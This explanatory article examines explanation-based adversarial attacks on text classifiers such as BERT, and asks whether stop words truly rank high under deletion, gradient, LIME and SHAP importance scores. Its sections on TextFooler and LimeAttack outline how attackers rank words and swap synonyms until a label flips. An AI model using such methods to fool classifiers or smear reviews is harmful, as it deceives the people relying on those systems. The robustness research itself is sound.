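# Stop words and function words in explanation-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers

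## What are stop words, and how does an explanation-based attack pick its words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. An adversarial attack changes a few words of the input so that the classifier gives a different label, although a human reader would still give the original one. Researchers use such attacks to test how robust a classifier is, but *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could reword genuine customer reviews to smear a competitor.

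Many attacks use importance scores to choose which words to change. An importance score measures how much one word of an input matters to the classifier's prediction. The attack scores every word and changes the highest-scoring words first. Several of these scores began as tools for explaining a classifier's decisions to people, which is why these attacks are called "explanation-based".

Common words such as "the", "is" or "me" often appear near the top of these rankings. Most attacks then discard them because they are on a list of stop words. It is not obvious whether the classifier relies on these words or the score only makes it look that way.

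### Word classes and word lists

Linguists divide the vocabulary into function words and content words. Function words mainly do grammatical work. They include articles ("the"), prepositions ("of"), pronouns ("me"), auxiliary verbs ("is") and conjunctions ("but"). Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of a sentence's meaning. In *Non-Zipfian Distribution of Stopwords or Function Words and Subset Selection Models*, Li and Fontanelli (2026) also count numerals and qualifiers such as "very" as function words, but they acknowledge that individual cases are open to debate.

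Stop words are common words on a fixed list that programmers tell their software to ignore. The textbook chapter *Stop words* credits Hans Peter Luhn with coining the term in 1960. Search engines commonly dropped these words, which saved computing time and improved results. People compile the lists without following a linguistic theory, often from word counts with some editing by hand, and other programmers copy them.

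Stop words and function words overlap heavily because grammatical words are so frequent. Li and Fontanelli found that a short list of 122 stop words included 46 of the 50 most frequent words in *Moby-Dick* and 48 of the 50 most frequent in the Brown Corpus, a collection of more than a million words of English. But 84 of the 302 stop words they took from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, are not function words. These include the nouns "amount" and "bottom" and the adjective "empty", which may well express the reviewer's opinion in a film review. spaCy's list also lacks the function words "shall", "unto" and "whilst".

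Stop word lists differ widely. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Of the 2,066 distinct words they contained, only 64 appeared on more than 80% of the lists, while 807 appeared on just one. Some of the variation looks accidental. The list in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, included "has" but not "does" and "very" but not "really", and it contained "computer" until 2011.

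For attacks on classifiers the negations matter most, since "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and with it the correct label. The common lists include them anyway:

| List | Entries | Negations on the list |
|---|---|---|
| NLTK | 198 | "no", "nor", "not"; "don't", "isn't", "won't" and other negated auxiliaries |
| spaCy | 326 (305 without contraction fragments) | "no", "nor", "not", "never", "none", "nothing", "nobody", "neither", "cannot", "without", "n't" |
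| Snowball | 175 | "no", "nor", "not", "cannot"; "don't", "isn't", "won't" and other negated auxiliaries |

NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit, is another standard Python library. In a July 2026 paper, Li and Fontanelli give the length of its stop word list as 198 words, and the Rust package *stop-words 0.10.0* on Docs.rs has an English list of the same length. An older NLTK list in Igor Brigadir's GitHub compilation has only 153 words, so "filtered with NLTK" can refer to different lists in papers from different years.

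Sources give two sizes for spaCy's stop word list. Li and Fontanelli count 305 entries, none of them contractions. A forum answer, *What is the best way to add/remove stop words with spacy?*, gives 326 for the list that the library loads, and Brigadir's compilation has the same figure. The difference of 21 fits seven contraction fragments, each stored with three kinds of apostrophe. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026), a paper about medical notes, prints the list with seven such fragments, and "n't" appears there three times.

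Before software filters out stop words, a tokenizer splits the text into units. The tokenizers in NLTK and spaCy split "don't" into "do" and "n't", so a filter whose list includes "not" but lacks "n't" will delete the negation from "do not like" and keep it in "don't like". Nothman and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the 52 lists they examined included "not", but only one included "n't"; spaCy had just added it.

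People who compile stop word lists sometimes consider a word's other meanings. Comments in the Snowball list, which comes from a project for reducing words to their stems, recommend leaving out the pronoun "mine" because of coal mines and warn that "us" may stand for the United States. Yet the list still includes "not". Filtering out "not" does little harm in a search engine, where a user who types it rarely wants documents about it, but in sentiment classification the same filter turns "not funny" into "funny".

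### What the classifier computes

Wang and colleagues write a classifier as a function $F$ from texts to labels. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which operate on numbers, so the first layer replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the word. Training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a convolutional and a recurrent network that represented each word with 200 numbers. They also attacked BERT, a much larger network that learns from a great deal of unlabelled text before it is trained on the labels.

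Later layers combine the vectors, and the last one produces a raw score $s_k$ for every label $k$. A final step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The classifier converts raw scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" into predicted probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, then returns the label with the highest probability. A predicted probability of 0.88 does not mean the classifier is right 88% of the time. The probability is still useful to an attacker, because it changes long before the label does.

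### Six ways to score a word

In what follows, $X$ is a text of $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The classifier assigns $X$ the label $y$, and $F_y(X)$ is the predicted probability of that label.

The deletion score, which other authors call occlusion or leave-one-out, is the simplest:

$$D_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ removed or replaced by a neutral placeholder. The score is how far the probability of the predicted label falls as a result. Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "not dull" a probability of 0.80 for "positive". If "dull" alone gets 0.10 and "not" alone gets 0.40, the deletion scores are 0.70 for "not" and 0.40 for "dull". When the deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, that rise equals the fall in the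 old label's probability, so the score doubles and label-changing words move up the ranking.

Deletion needs one query to the classifier per word, plus one for the whole text. An attacker who has the network itself can instead use its derivatives. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of $F_y$ with respect to every embedding at once, and the length of that gradient is the gradient norm:

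$$G_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F_y(X)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

The gradient norm measures how fast the probability changes when the word's vector moves slightly in the most sensitive direction. It has no sign, so a word that counts against the label can score as high as one that supports it. Some implementations take the derivative of the training loss or the raw score $s_y$ instead of the probability.

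Gradient times input brings the sign back by multiplying the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$GI_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F_y(X)}{\partial e_i}$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the probability would fall if zeros replaced the word's vector. It approximates a deletion score with little computation, though it keeps the word's position in the sentence. The estimate uses the slope at one point, but a network's output rarely follows a straight line as the vector shrinks to zero.

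Integrated gradients deal with that by averaging the slope along the way. The method starts from a baseline $E'$, a set of embeddings that stands for an empty or neutral input (all zeros, for instance), and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings $E$:

$$IG_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_y\big(E' + \alpha (E - E')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The result is the word's share of the total change in probability between the baseline and the actual text, so the scores of all the words add up to $F_y(E) - F_y(E')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps, and someone has to choose the baseline.

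LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the network. It makes many variants of the text by deleting or masking random sets of words, runs the classifier on each variant and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_k \pi_k \Big( F_y(X_k) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^n \theta_i z_{ki} \Big)^2 + \Omega(\theta)$$

Here, $z_{ki}$ is 1 if variant $k$ keeps word $i$ and 0 if not, $\pi_k$ is a weight that should favour variants close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises models with many non-zero coefficients. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the importance score, which measures how much the word's presence raises the output on average across the neighbourhood of the text.

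LIME's advantage for an attacker is that it still works when the classifier returns only a label. Deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so nearly every deletion score is then zero. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore fits the linear model to labels instead of probabilities, using as many masked variants as the text has words. It sets the width $\sigma$ in the weight $\pi = \exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$ to 25. With the formula as printed and a distance $d$ between 0 and 1, every weight is above 0.998, so the fit is practically unweighted. Where probabilities were available, Zhu and colleagues found no significant advantage for such methods over plain deletion.

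SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, borrows an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all words in the text, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the label when only the words in $S$ remain. The SHAP score measures how much a word adds to this probability, averaged over every order in which the words could be added back to an empty text. The deletion score is the term in this sum where every other word is already present. A 20-word text has about a million subsets, so the software uses a sample or an approximation.

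The phrase "not dull" shows how an attacker's ranking of words can depend on the score used. Suppose the empty text gets a probability of 0.50. "Not" lowers it by 0.10 when added first and raises it by 0.70 when added after "dull". SHAP averages these two changes, so "not" scores 0.30. "Dull" lowers the probability by 0.40 when added first and raises it by 0.40 when added after "not", so its SHAP score is zero, although its deletion score was 0.40. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things about the same classifier.

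### Rank, then replace

The common form of the attack has two steps. The attacker scores the words and sorts them, then goes down the list and replaces one word after another until the label changes. Jin and colleagues define a successful adversarial example $X_{adv}$ by two conditions, a changed label and a similarity to the original that stays above a threshold:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad Sim(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

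TextFooler is the usual reference point for these attacks. It ranks the words once, by deletion score, and removes stop words from the ranking. For the top word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, whose vectors lie close to the word's own in an embedding space built for finding synonyms. It discards candidates with a different part of speech and tries each of the rest in the sentence. A separate sentence encoder then compares each new sentence with the old one, and TextFooler rejects candidates that fall below a similarity threshold. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the old one and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the original label's probability and moves on to the next word.

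On a set of one-sentence film reviews, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words, or about three in an average review of 20. An attack took 166 queries on average. Ranking the words is appealing because it takes only about 20 of those queries and helps the attacker decide where to use the rest. These results are from 2019, on classifiers that are small by current standards.

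LimeAttack follows the same two steps, but it ranks words with LIME, and its search carries forward ten partly altered texts at a time instead of one. An attacker with full access to the network can rank words by gradients. Jin and colleagues call word selection trivial in that case, which is true if the aim is only to get some ranking quickly.

The requirement to preserve meaning is the weakest part of the definition. Anyone can check whether the label changed, but whether the meaning survived is a judgement, which the attack leaves to a similarity score. In the film-review experiment, the average similarity was 0.65 out of a maximum of 1. Jin and colleagues also had human judges assess 100 sentences for each of two tasks, but the attack itself accepts or rejects words without human review.

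### Faithful and plausible

An attacker only needs a word ranking that leads to a changed label, but someone who reads that ranking as an explanation needs more from it. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a human reader.

A classifier labels the review "The film is superb" positive. One explanation ranks "superb" as the most important word, and another ranks "the" highest. Almost any reader will find the "superb" explanation more plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what the classifier learned, which the two rankings don't show. If professional critics wrote most of the positive reviews in the training data and tended to write "the film", while amateurs wrote the negative ones and used "this movie", a classifier could label many reviews correctly by associating "the" with praise. The "the" explanation would then be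 the faithful one, however implausible it looks. If the classifier had learned to rely on "superb" instead, the "superb" explanation would be faithful.

A high score for "the" has at least three possible origins. It may be a score artefact. Deleting the word leaves "film is superb", and the probability may drop because this input is unnatural, even if the model makes no use of "the" in ordinary sentences. The score may also come from a model artefact, where the trained model depends on the word although neither the task nor the labelled data justifies it. Or the dependence may reflect a dataset regularity, a real association between "the" and the label in the training texts, as in the example of the critics and the amateurs. An attack that removes "the" from its list by rule does not distinguish between these origins.

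## How often do function words rank among the most important?

Stop words would often land near the top of an importance ranking even if the ranking were random, because texts contain so many of them. If a share $q$ of a text's words are stop words, the chance that a random top $k$ includes at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If the words of a text with 45% stop words are ranked at random, the chance that at least one stop word lands in the top five is $1 - 0.55^5$, or 95%. This formula treats each place in the ranking as an independent draw. In a 20-word review with nine stop words, where no word can take two places, the chance is 97%. An attacker who finds a stop word such as "the" or "is" in the top five therefore learns almost nothing about the classifier.

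The average number of stop words in the top five is more informative. If the five words were chosen at random, they would include 2.25 stop words on average, and the average over 1,000 texts would almost always be within 0.1 of that. An average of 2.5 would therefore be good evidence that stop words score higher than chance, and 2.0 would be good evidence that they score lower. Yet even at 2.0, more than 90% of the texts would probably have a stop word in the top five.

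Another way to put this is to divide a word class's share of the top-ranked words by its share of all words, so that 1 means chance. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, do this separately for words of similar rarity:

$$E(c, b) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{top } 1\%,\, b)}{P(c \mid b)}$$

Masud and Parvez studied which words in a set of bad medical advice cause a chat model trained on it to misbehave on unrelated questions. Their study did not cover classifiers, but it shows why comparisons between word classes should account for predictability. In a Qwen model, confident-sounding words received 2.6 times their share of the highest scores. Within bands of words that a language model finds about equally surprising, the median ratio was only 1.10, so most of the excess came from how unpredictable the words were. Function words tend to be easy to predict, so a fair test would compare "the" with equally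 predictable content words.

### Eight rankings of one review

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the top-ranked words across several classifiers and scoring methods. They used three tasks: classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, classifying single sentences from film reviews in the same way (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), and separating genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fakes written by crowdworkers. The Yelp reviews averaged 135 words, the TripAdvisor reviews averaged 164, and the film sentences averaged 20.

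The four classifiers trained for each task were a support vector machine (SVM), which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights; XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a type of recurrent network; and BERT. Accuracy ranged from 75.9% for XGBoost on SST to 95.5% for BERT on Yelp.

Each classifier had a built-in importance score. For the SVM, it was the size of a word's weight, and for XGBoost, the average improvement in training loss when a tree splits on the word. For the two networks, it was the word's attention weight, which determines how much the word contributes when the network combines the words into one vector. Lai and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on every classifier.

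One example lists the ten most important words in a Yelp review praising a burrito restaurant, as ranked by built-in importance and by LIME. For the SVM, LIME's top ten includes "the", "be", "and" and "you", along with "fresh" and "favorite". Those first four are on both the NLTK and spaCy stop word lists. The top ten also includes "even" and "always", which are only on spaCy's list, so six of the ten words are stop words by that list.

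The review has 54 distinct words, of which 19 are on NLTK's list and 26 on spaCy's. The rankings include each distinct word only once, so a random top ten would contain 3.5 stop words by NLTK's list and 4.8 by spaCy's. Counting all eight printed rankings gives:

| Classifier | Built-in, NLTK | Built-in, spaCy | LIME, NLTK | LIME, spaCy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| XGBoost | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
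| LSTM | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| BERT | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Random top ten | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

LIME's top ten for the SVM contains four stop words, which is close to what chance would produce. A random top ten would contain at least four about half the time. Even XGBoost's five would come up in 23% of random draws. Averaged over the eight rankings, the counts are 2.8 and 4.5, both slightly below chance. This review gives no reason to think that stop words score unusually high, but one review isn't enough to settle the question.

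Much of the gap between the two lists comes from "always", which appears in six of the eight rankings and is on spaCy's list but not NLTK's. The reviewer wrote that the ingredients are "always fresh", so the word may well count as praise, and as an adverb it isn't a function word.

Only one word from NLTK's list is in the top ten by the SVM's own weights, compared with four by LIME. This doesn't necessarily mean LIME is wrong, because "the" occurs four times in the review. If the SVM counts words, a small weight adds up over four occurrences, and LIME by default removes all four at once. LIME also had little information about the SVM's output, which was only a label, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME 0.999 or 0.001 in place of a probability.

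### Word classes in three tasks

Across the whole test sets, adjectives were more prominent among the important words in sentiment classification than in deception detection, as Lai and colleagues had expected. Based on earlier work, they had also expected pronouns to matter for spotting fake reviews, but pronouns did not always score highly. The LSTM's attention gave nouns heavy weight in that task. In every case, determiners such as "the" and "a" made up a smaller share of the important words than of all words in the texts.

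The result for determiners is evidence against the idea that function words generally fill the top ranks, though the counting method may exaggerate it. The baseline is "all words in the test set", which seems to include repeats. In the burrito review, "the" accounts for four of 67 words, or 6%, but can take only one place in a top ten. A random ranking of the distinct words would give it 2% of the places on average. Determiners could therefore fall well below the baseline even if the scores were pure noise.

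The words ranked highest by LIME and SHAP usually had a mix of word classes closer to that of the whole text than those ranked highest by the built-in scores, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT. One possible reason is that LIME and SHAP produce noisier rankings, since a random ranking would reproduce the mix of the whole text. Another is that a classifier may use a wider range of words than its largest weights suggest, in which case LIME and SHAP would be more accurate. The measure is a single distance over all word classes, so it doesn't show whether function words in particular ranked higher.

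In nearly every comparison, the top words from different scoring methods overlapped more than random selections would. The exception was BERT with SHAP. Still, the overlap was often low, and it was not much higher for the single top word than for longer lists.

### Six scoring methods on one classifier

Lai and colleagues varied both the classifier and the score. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) kept the classifier fixed, which makes differences between the scores easier to see. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar".

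They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 549,000 sentence pairs and examined its predictions on 9,842 others. For each pair, they took the four words with the highest scores under each method, because human annotators had marked an average of four words as important. They tested integrated gradients both as defined earlier and without the final multiplication by the embedding, which leaves only the averaged slope.

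The shares of stop words and punctuation below come from working backwards from their published chi-square statistics, which these whole percentages reproduce:

| Who or what chose the top four | Stop words | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 14% | 1% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Human annotators | 20% | 1% |
| SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| Integrated gradients | 34% | 10% |
| Integrated gradients, slope only | 38% | 9% |
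| Gradient times input | 40% | 11% |

The share of stop words selected varies widely between methods, even for a single classifier on a single set of texts. Gradient times input selects almost three times as many stop words as the plain gradient. Kamp and colleagues report no statistically significant differences among the upper four rows or among the lower three. But their statistics can be reproduced only by entering each percentage as a count out of 100, when the real number of selected words is around 39,000, so the tests were far too weak to show that any of these methods behave alike.

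Kamp and colleagues describe the higher figures for punctuation as a preference built into the scoring methods. Nearly every sentence pair contains two full stops whatever its label, so the classifier can hardly use them to tell the labels apart. They suggest that these methods may find the right area of the sentence but miss the exact word. A simpler possibility is that the figures are close to chance. The texts average 24.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so two full stops make up about 8% of a text, and a random selection would contain about as much punctuation as integrated gradients and gradient times input select. If the stop word share of these texts is near 45%, the stop word figures of 34% to 40% aren't an excess either. On that reading, three of the methods are close to random in their choice of word class, and the other three avoid function words about as much as people do.

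The same doubt applies to determiners. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", in which every method compared had selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them, and gradient times input selected the determiner in about half. They present the second result as a systematic preference for determiners, but choosing between the two words at random would give much the same rate.

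Kamp and colleagues also asked whether the methods agree better on phrases than on single words, since one method may select "the" and another "ships" from the same phrase. For this they selected every word that scored above both its neighbours and the text's average, so the number of selected words varied. Their measure counts a selected word as 1 if both methods chose it and 0.5 if only one did, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Average agreement was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases. Random selections would reach 0.54 and 0.57, so they conclude that the methods do agree better on phrases.

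Those two baselines assume four selected words per text, but the methods selected between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, and larger selections overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues also computed a better baseline by comparing each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores. This baseline averages 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases over the six methods. Agreement is only about 0.03 above it in both cases, so most of the apparent improvement from words to phrases seems to come from having fewer phrases than words to choose from.

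Agreement between individual pairs of methods also varied widely around these averages. LIME and SHAP had an agreement of 0.78 on single words. The slope-only version of integrated gradients agreed more with its own shuffled copy than with any other method, although it did slightly better under a stricter cutoff.

The share of stop words may also depend on the task or the model. Kamp and colleagues report roughly 40% for slope-only integrated gradients. They contrast this with the 10% that Ramnath and colleagues reported in 2020 for the five top-scoring words in BERT's layers when the model answers questions about a passage.

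### Measurements on newer models

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 are less direct. The closest to a count is in *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which examined LayoutLMv3, a model that processes a scanned document's text, layout and image together. *DocXEval* collected the top-scoring 1% of words in every document and found that stop words dominated on all five datasets, for every class shown. Some informative content words also appeared, such as "Dear" and "Mr." for letters.

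Saifullah and colleagues suspect that stop words dominate largely because they are so common, but they do not correct for frequency. Their chart also seems to group all stop words under one label while counting each content word separately, which would put the stop-word label on top in almost any English text. A word's score includes the effect of its position on the page, so "the" can rank highly because of where it appears. Only two of the five datasets involve labelling whole documents.

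The available comparison for large language models used as classifiers excludes stop words by design. *DMDIntel* (2026) trained Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Mistral models to detect sentiment, hate speech and fake posts. It then had GPT-4.1 rank the influential words in each text, apart from stop words, and graded scoring methods by how many of those words they recovered. A method that correctly showed a model's reliance on "the" would get no credit. The printed examples of GPT-4.1's rankings still include "not", "out" and "nothing", so the exclusion was not applied consistently.

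*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) averaged importance scores by word class for models that predict the next word. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, function words had some of the lowest averages, and prepositions had the lowest. One advantage of averaging is that a class doesn't score higher just because it is common. But predicting the next word from the previous ten is a different task from labelling a review, and a class with a low average can still include some of the top-ranked words.

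*Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for instructions given to chat models. Nouns made up 47% to 66% of the words that mattered significantly, depending on which of four models received the prompt. The analysis covers seven short prompts, so it is weak evidence about the texts that classifiers label.

### Why a count does not reveal the cause

Kamp and colleagues used the same classifier and texts throughout their comparison, so the gap between 14% and 40% stop words must come from the scoring methods. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok found such differences even with random labels. But the gap doesn't show which method is closer to what the classifier uses. The plain gradient's low figure is more plausible because it resembles the human choice, yet the method could still be the less faithful of the two.

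Even if function words were clearly more common among the top-ranked words than in the text overall, that would not identify the cause. For example, if "the" made up 6% of the words in a collection of reviews and 12% of the top-ranked words, the ratio would be 2 whether the excess came from a score artefact, a model artefact or a dataset regularity.

Importance scores for function words are also harder to interpret in transformers such as BERT, because each layer mixes information from neighbouring words into a word's vector. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) averaged the vectors of only the determiners, pronouns and prepositions in a document and trained a simple classifier on the averages. In the early layers of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, this classifier did worse than one trained on the content words, but in deeper layers it came close. The function words' vectors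 had evidently absorbed information about the document's content. A high score for "the" may therefore mean that the network used that position to carry information from other words, even if the article itself contributes nothing.

A ranking scores words one at a time, so stop words may each rank low but still contribute a good deal together. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing every stop word from the input lowered the score of Llama 3 8B on one benchmark from 0.430 to 0.365, while removing only the articles lowered it to 0.415. Some of the loss from removing every stop word may occur because the remaining text is unnatural.

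## Can the importance score itself push function words up?

The choice of score affects how many function words reach the top of a ranking, even with the same classifier and texts. Gradient and deletion scores can both rank "the" highly when the classifier makes little use of it, but for different reasons.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Take a classifier small enough to work out by hand. It represents each word with two numbers, adds up the words' embeddings and applies the weights (2, −1) to get a raw score for "positive":

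$$s = \sum_i \left(2\,e_{i,1} - e_{i,2}\right)$$

Suppose "the" has the embedding (0.1, 0.1) and "awful" has (−1, 1). The gradient of $s$ with respect to any word's embedding is (2, −1), so the gradient norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for both words. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.1$ for "the" and $-2 - 1 = -3$ for "awful". Deleting "the" lowers the raw score by 0.1 and deleting "awful" raises it by 3, which matches the gradient-times-input values.

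The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word, while gradient times input estimates the word's contribution to the current output. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes the same distinction between "local" and "global" methods. This classifier is equally sensitive to "the" and "awful" because it treats every position alike, but "the" contributes almost nothing. Anyone who reads the gradient norm as a contribution will wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on both words equally.

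Sensitivity is still somewhat useful to an attacker. Replacing "the" with a strongly positive word would raise the score nearly as much as adding that word to the sentence, but hardly any such replacement preserves the meaning.

In a real network the gradient differs from word to word, so the example doesn't settle which score is better. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this by planting words they knew mattered. They added invented tokens to some training texts and set the labels of those texts by the tokens alone. In the simplest version a single token determined the label, and in another the order of two tokens did. The trained classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted tokens must have decided the label.

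A good score should therefore put these tokens first. The table gives the share of the top place (for one token) or top two places (for a pair) that they took in the film-review sentences of SST:

| Score | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
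| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients from the padding token | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients from the mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient times input does well on the LSTM, as the two-number example would suggest, but fails on BERT, where the gradient norm is almost perfect. In 71% of the BERT texts with one planted token, gradient times input gave the top score to a word that had no bearing on the label. These errors are about as close to pure score artefacts as an experiment can produce. The figures don't show how many of those words were function words, but a score that misses the decisive word will often rank a function word first, since texts contain so many.

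This fits the earlier result for DistilBERT, where the plain gradient selected few stop words and gradient times input selected many. The plain gradient's low share of stop words therefore looks like a sign of accuracy, at least for models of the BERT family. However, Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and an invented token that determines the label by itself may be easier to find than the weaker cues in ordinary text.

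The result also depends on how the gradient is turned into a score. Using the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length cut BERT's result for one token from 0.99 to about 0.4. Positive and negative components cancel in a mean, so a word can have a large gradient and a score near zero.

For BERT, integrated gradients from zeros and gradient times input gave identical results in all nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern. The reason may be layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. If the scores refer to the vectors that enter this step, shrinking one of them has almost no effect until it is practically zero. The slope along the line from zero to the vector is then close to zero for every word, and the ranking depends on tiny differences. Taking more steps along that line would not help, which fits Bastings and colleagues' finding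 that 1,000 steps were no better than 100.

### When the output stops responding

A gradient describes the network at one point, and a network may have stopped responding to a word precisely because the evidence is already strong. This is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

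The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, although the whole output comes from $x$.

For example, suppose $x = 2$ represents "superb" and "the" adds a constant 0.05 to the output. The gradient is 0 for "superb" and 0.05 for "the", so "the" ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the input still leaves the score for "superb" at 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced to solve this problem, give "superb" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 0.05.

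Deletion handles this case correctly but fails when two words carry the same evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and each contributes $x = 1$, removing either one leaves the output of $f$ at 1. Both words then have a deletion score of zero, so "the" outranks them with a score of 0.05. Integrated gradients and SHAP would give each of the two words 0.5. Reviewers repeat their opinions in long reviews, so this redundancy may well be common there.

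Saturation in the final softmax affects rankings less. With two labels, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the difference between the raw scores multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A confident prediction therefore shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. For integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path, so the order can change. With the mask token as the baseline, Bastings and colleagues found that switching from raw scores to probabilities lowered BERT's result for one planted token from 0.71 to 0.48.

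### Long vectors and common words

Gradient times input grows with the length of the word's embedding. If "the" had the embedding (1, 1) in the two-number classifier instead of (0.1, 0.1), its score would be 1 instead of 0.1. The scores of function words therefore depend partly on whether common words have long or short embeddings.

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, and they use this to justify a baseline of zeros. The evidence from embeddings trained on unlabelled text is mixed. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) reports that in embeddings from random-walk language models, more frequent words have longer vectors, which emphasises words such as "the". In embeddings from skip-gram with negative sampling, which learns to predict a word's neighbours, informative words have longer vectors.

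Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, describe the skip-gram result more exactly. The squared length of a word's vector reflects how far the word shifts the distribution of words around it:

$$KL(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w)\, \log \frac{p(w' \mid w)}{p(w')}$$

Here $p(w')$ is the overall frequency of the word $w'$, and $p(w' \mid w)$ is its frequency near $w$. "The" appears near almost everything, so the two frequencies are similar and the sum is small. The relationship held after Oyama and colleagues removed effects of frequency alone. So a classifier built on skip-gram vectors starts with short vectors for "the" and "of", which should reduce their gradient-times-input scores. Another kind of embedding may have the opposite effect, and training on the labels can change the vectors' lengths in either case.

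### What counts as an absent word?

Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. In the two-number classifier, a word's score reduces to its contribution minus that of its baseline vector. With a baseline of zeros, "the" scores 0.1 and "awful" scores −3. If the baseline vector for each word is instead (−0.7, 0.6), which contributes −2, the scores become 2.1 for "the" and −1 for "awful". "The" now has the larger score because the classifier scores the supposedly empty baseline as rather negative, which makes a neutral word look positive by comparison.

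Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that conveys no information and gives an output near zero. For a two-label classifier, this must refer to the raw score, because a probability near zero for "positive" would mean near certainty of "negative". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the outputs for texts made only of mask tokens and texts made only of padding tokens. (The mask token is the placeholder that BERT learns to fill in during its first training, and the padding token brings short texts to a common length.) At 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. But at ten tokens it was 0.48 for masks, so the mask token may not be neutral in a short review.

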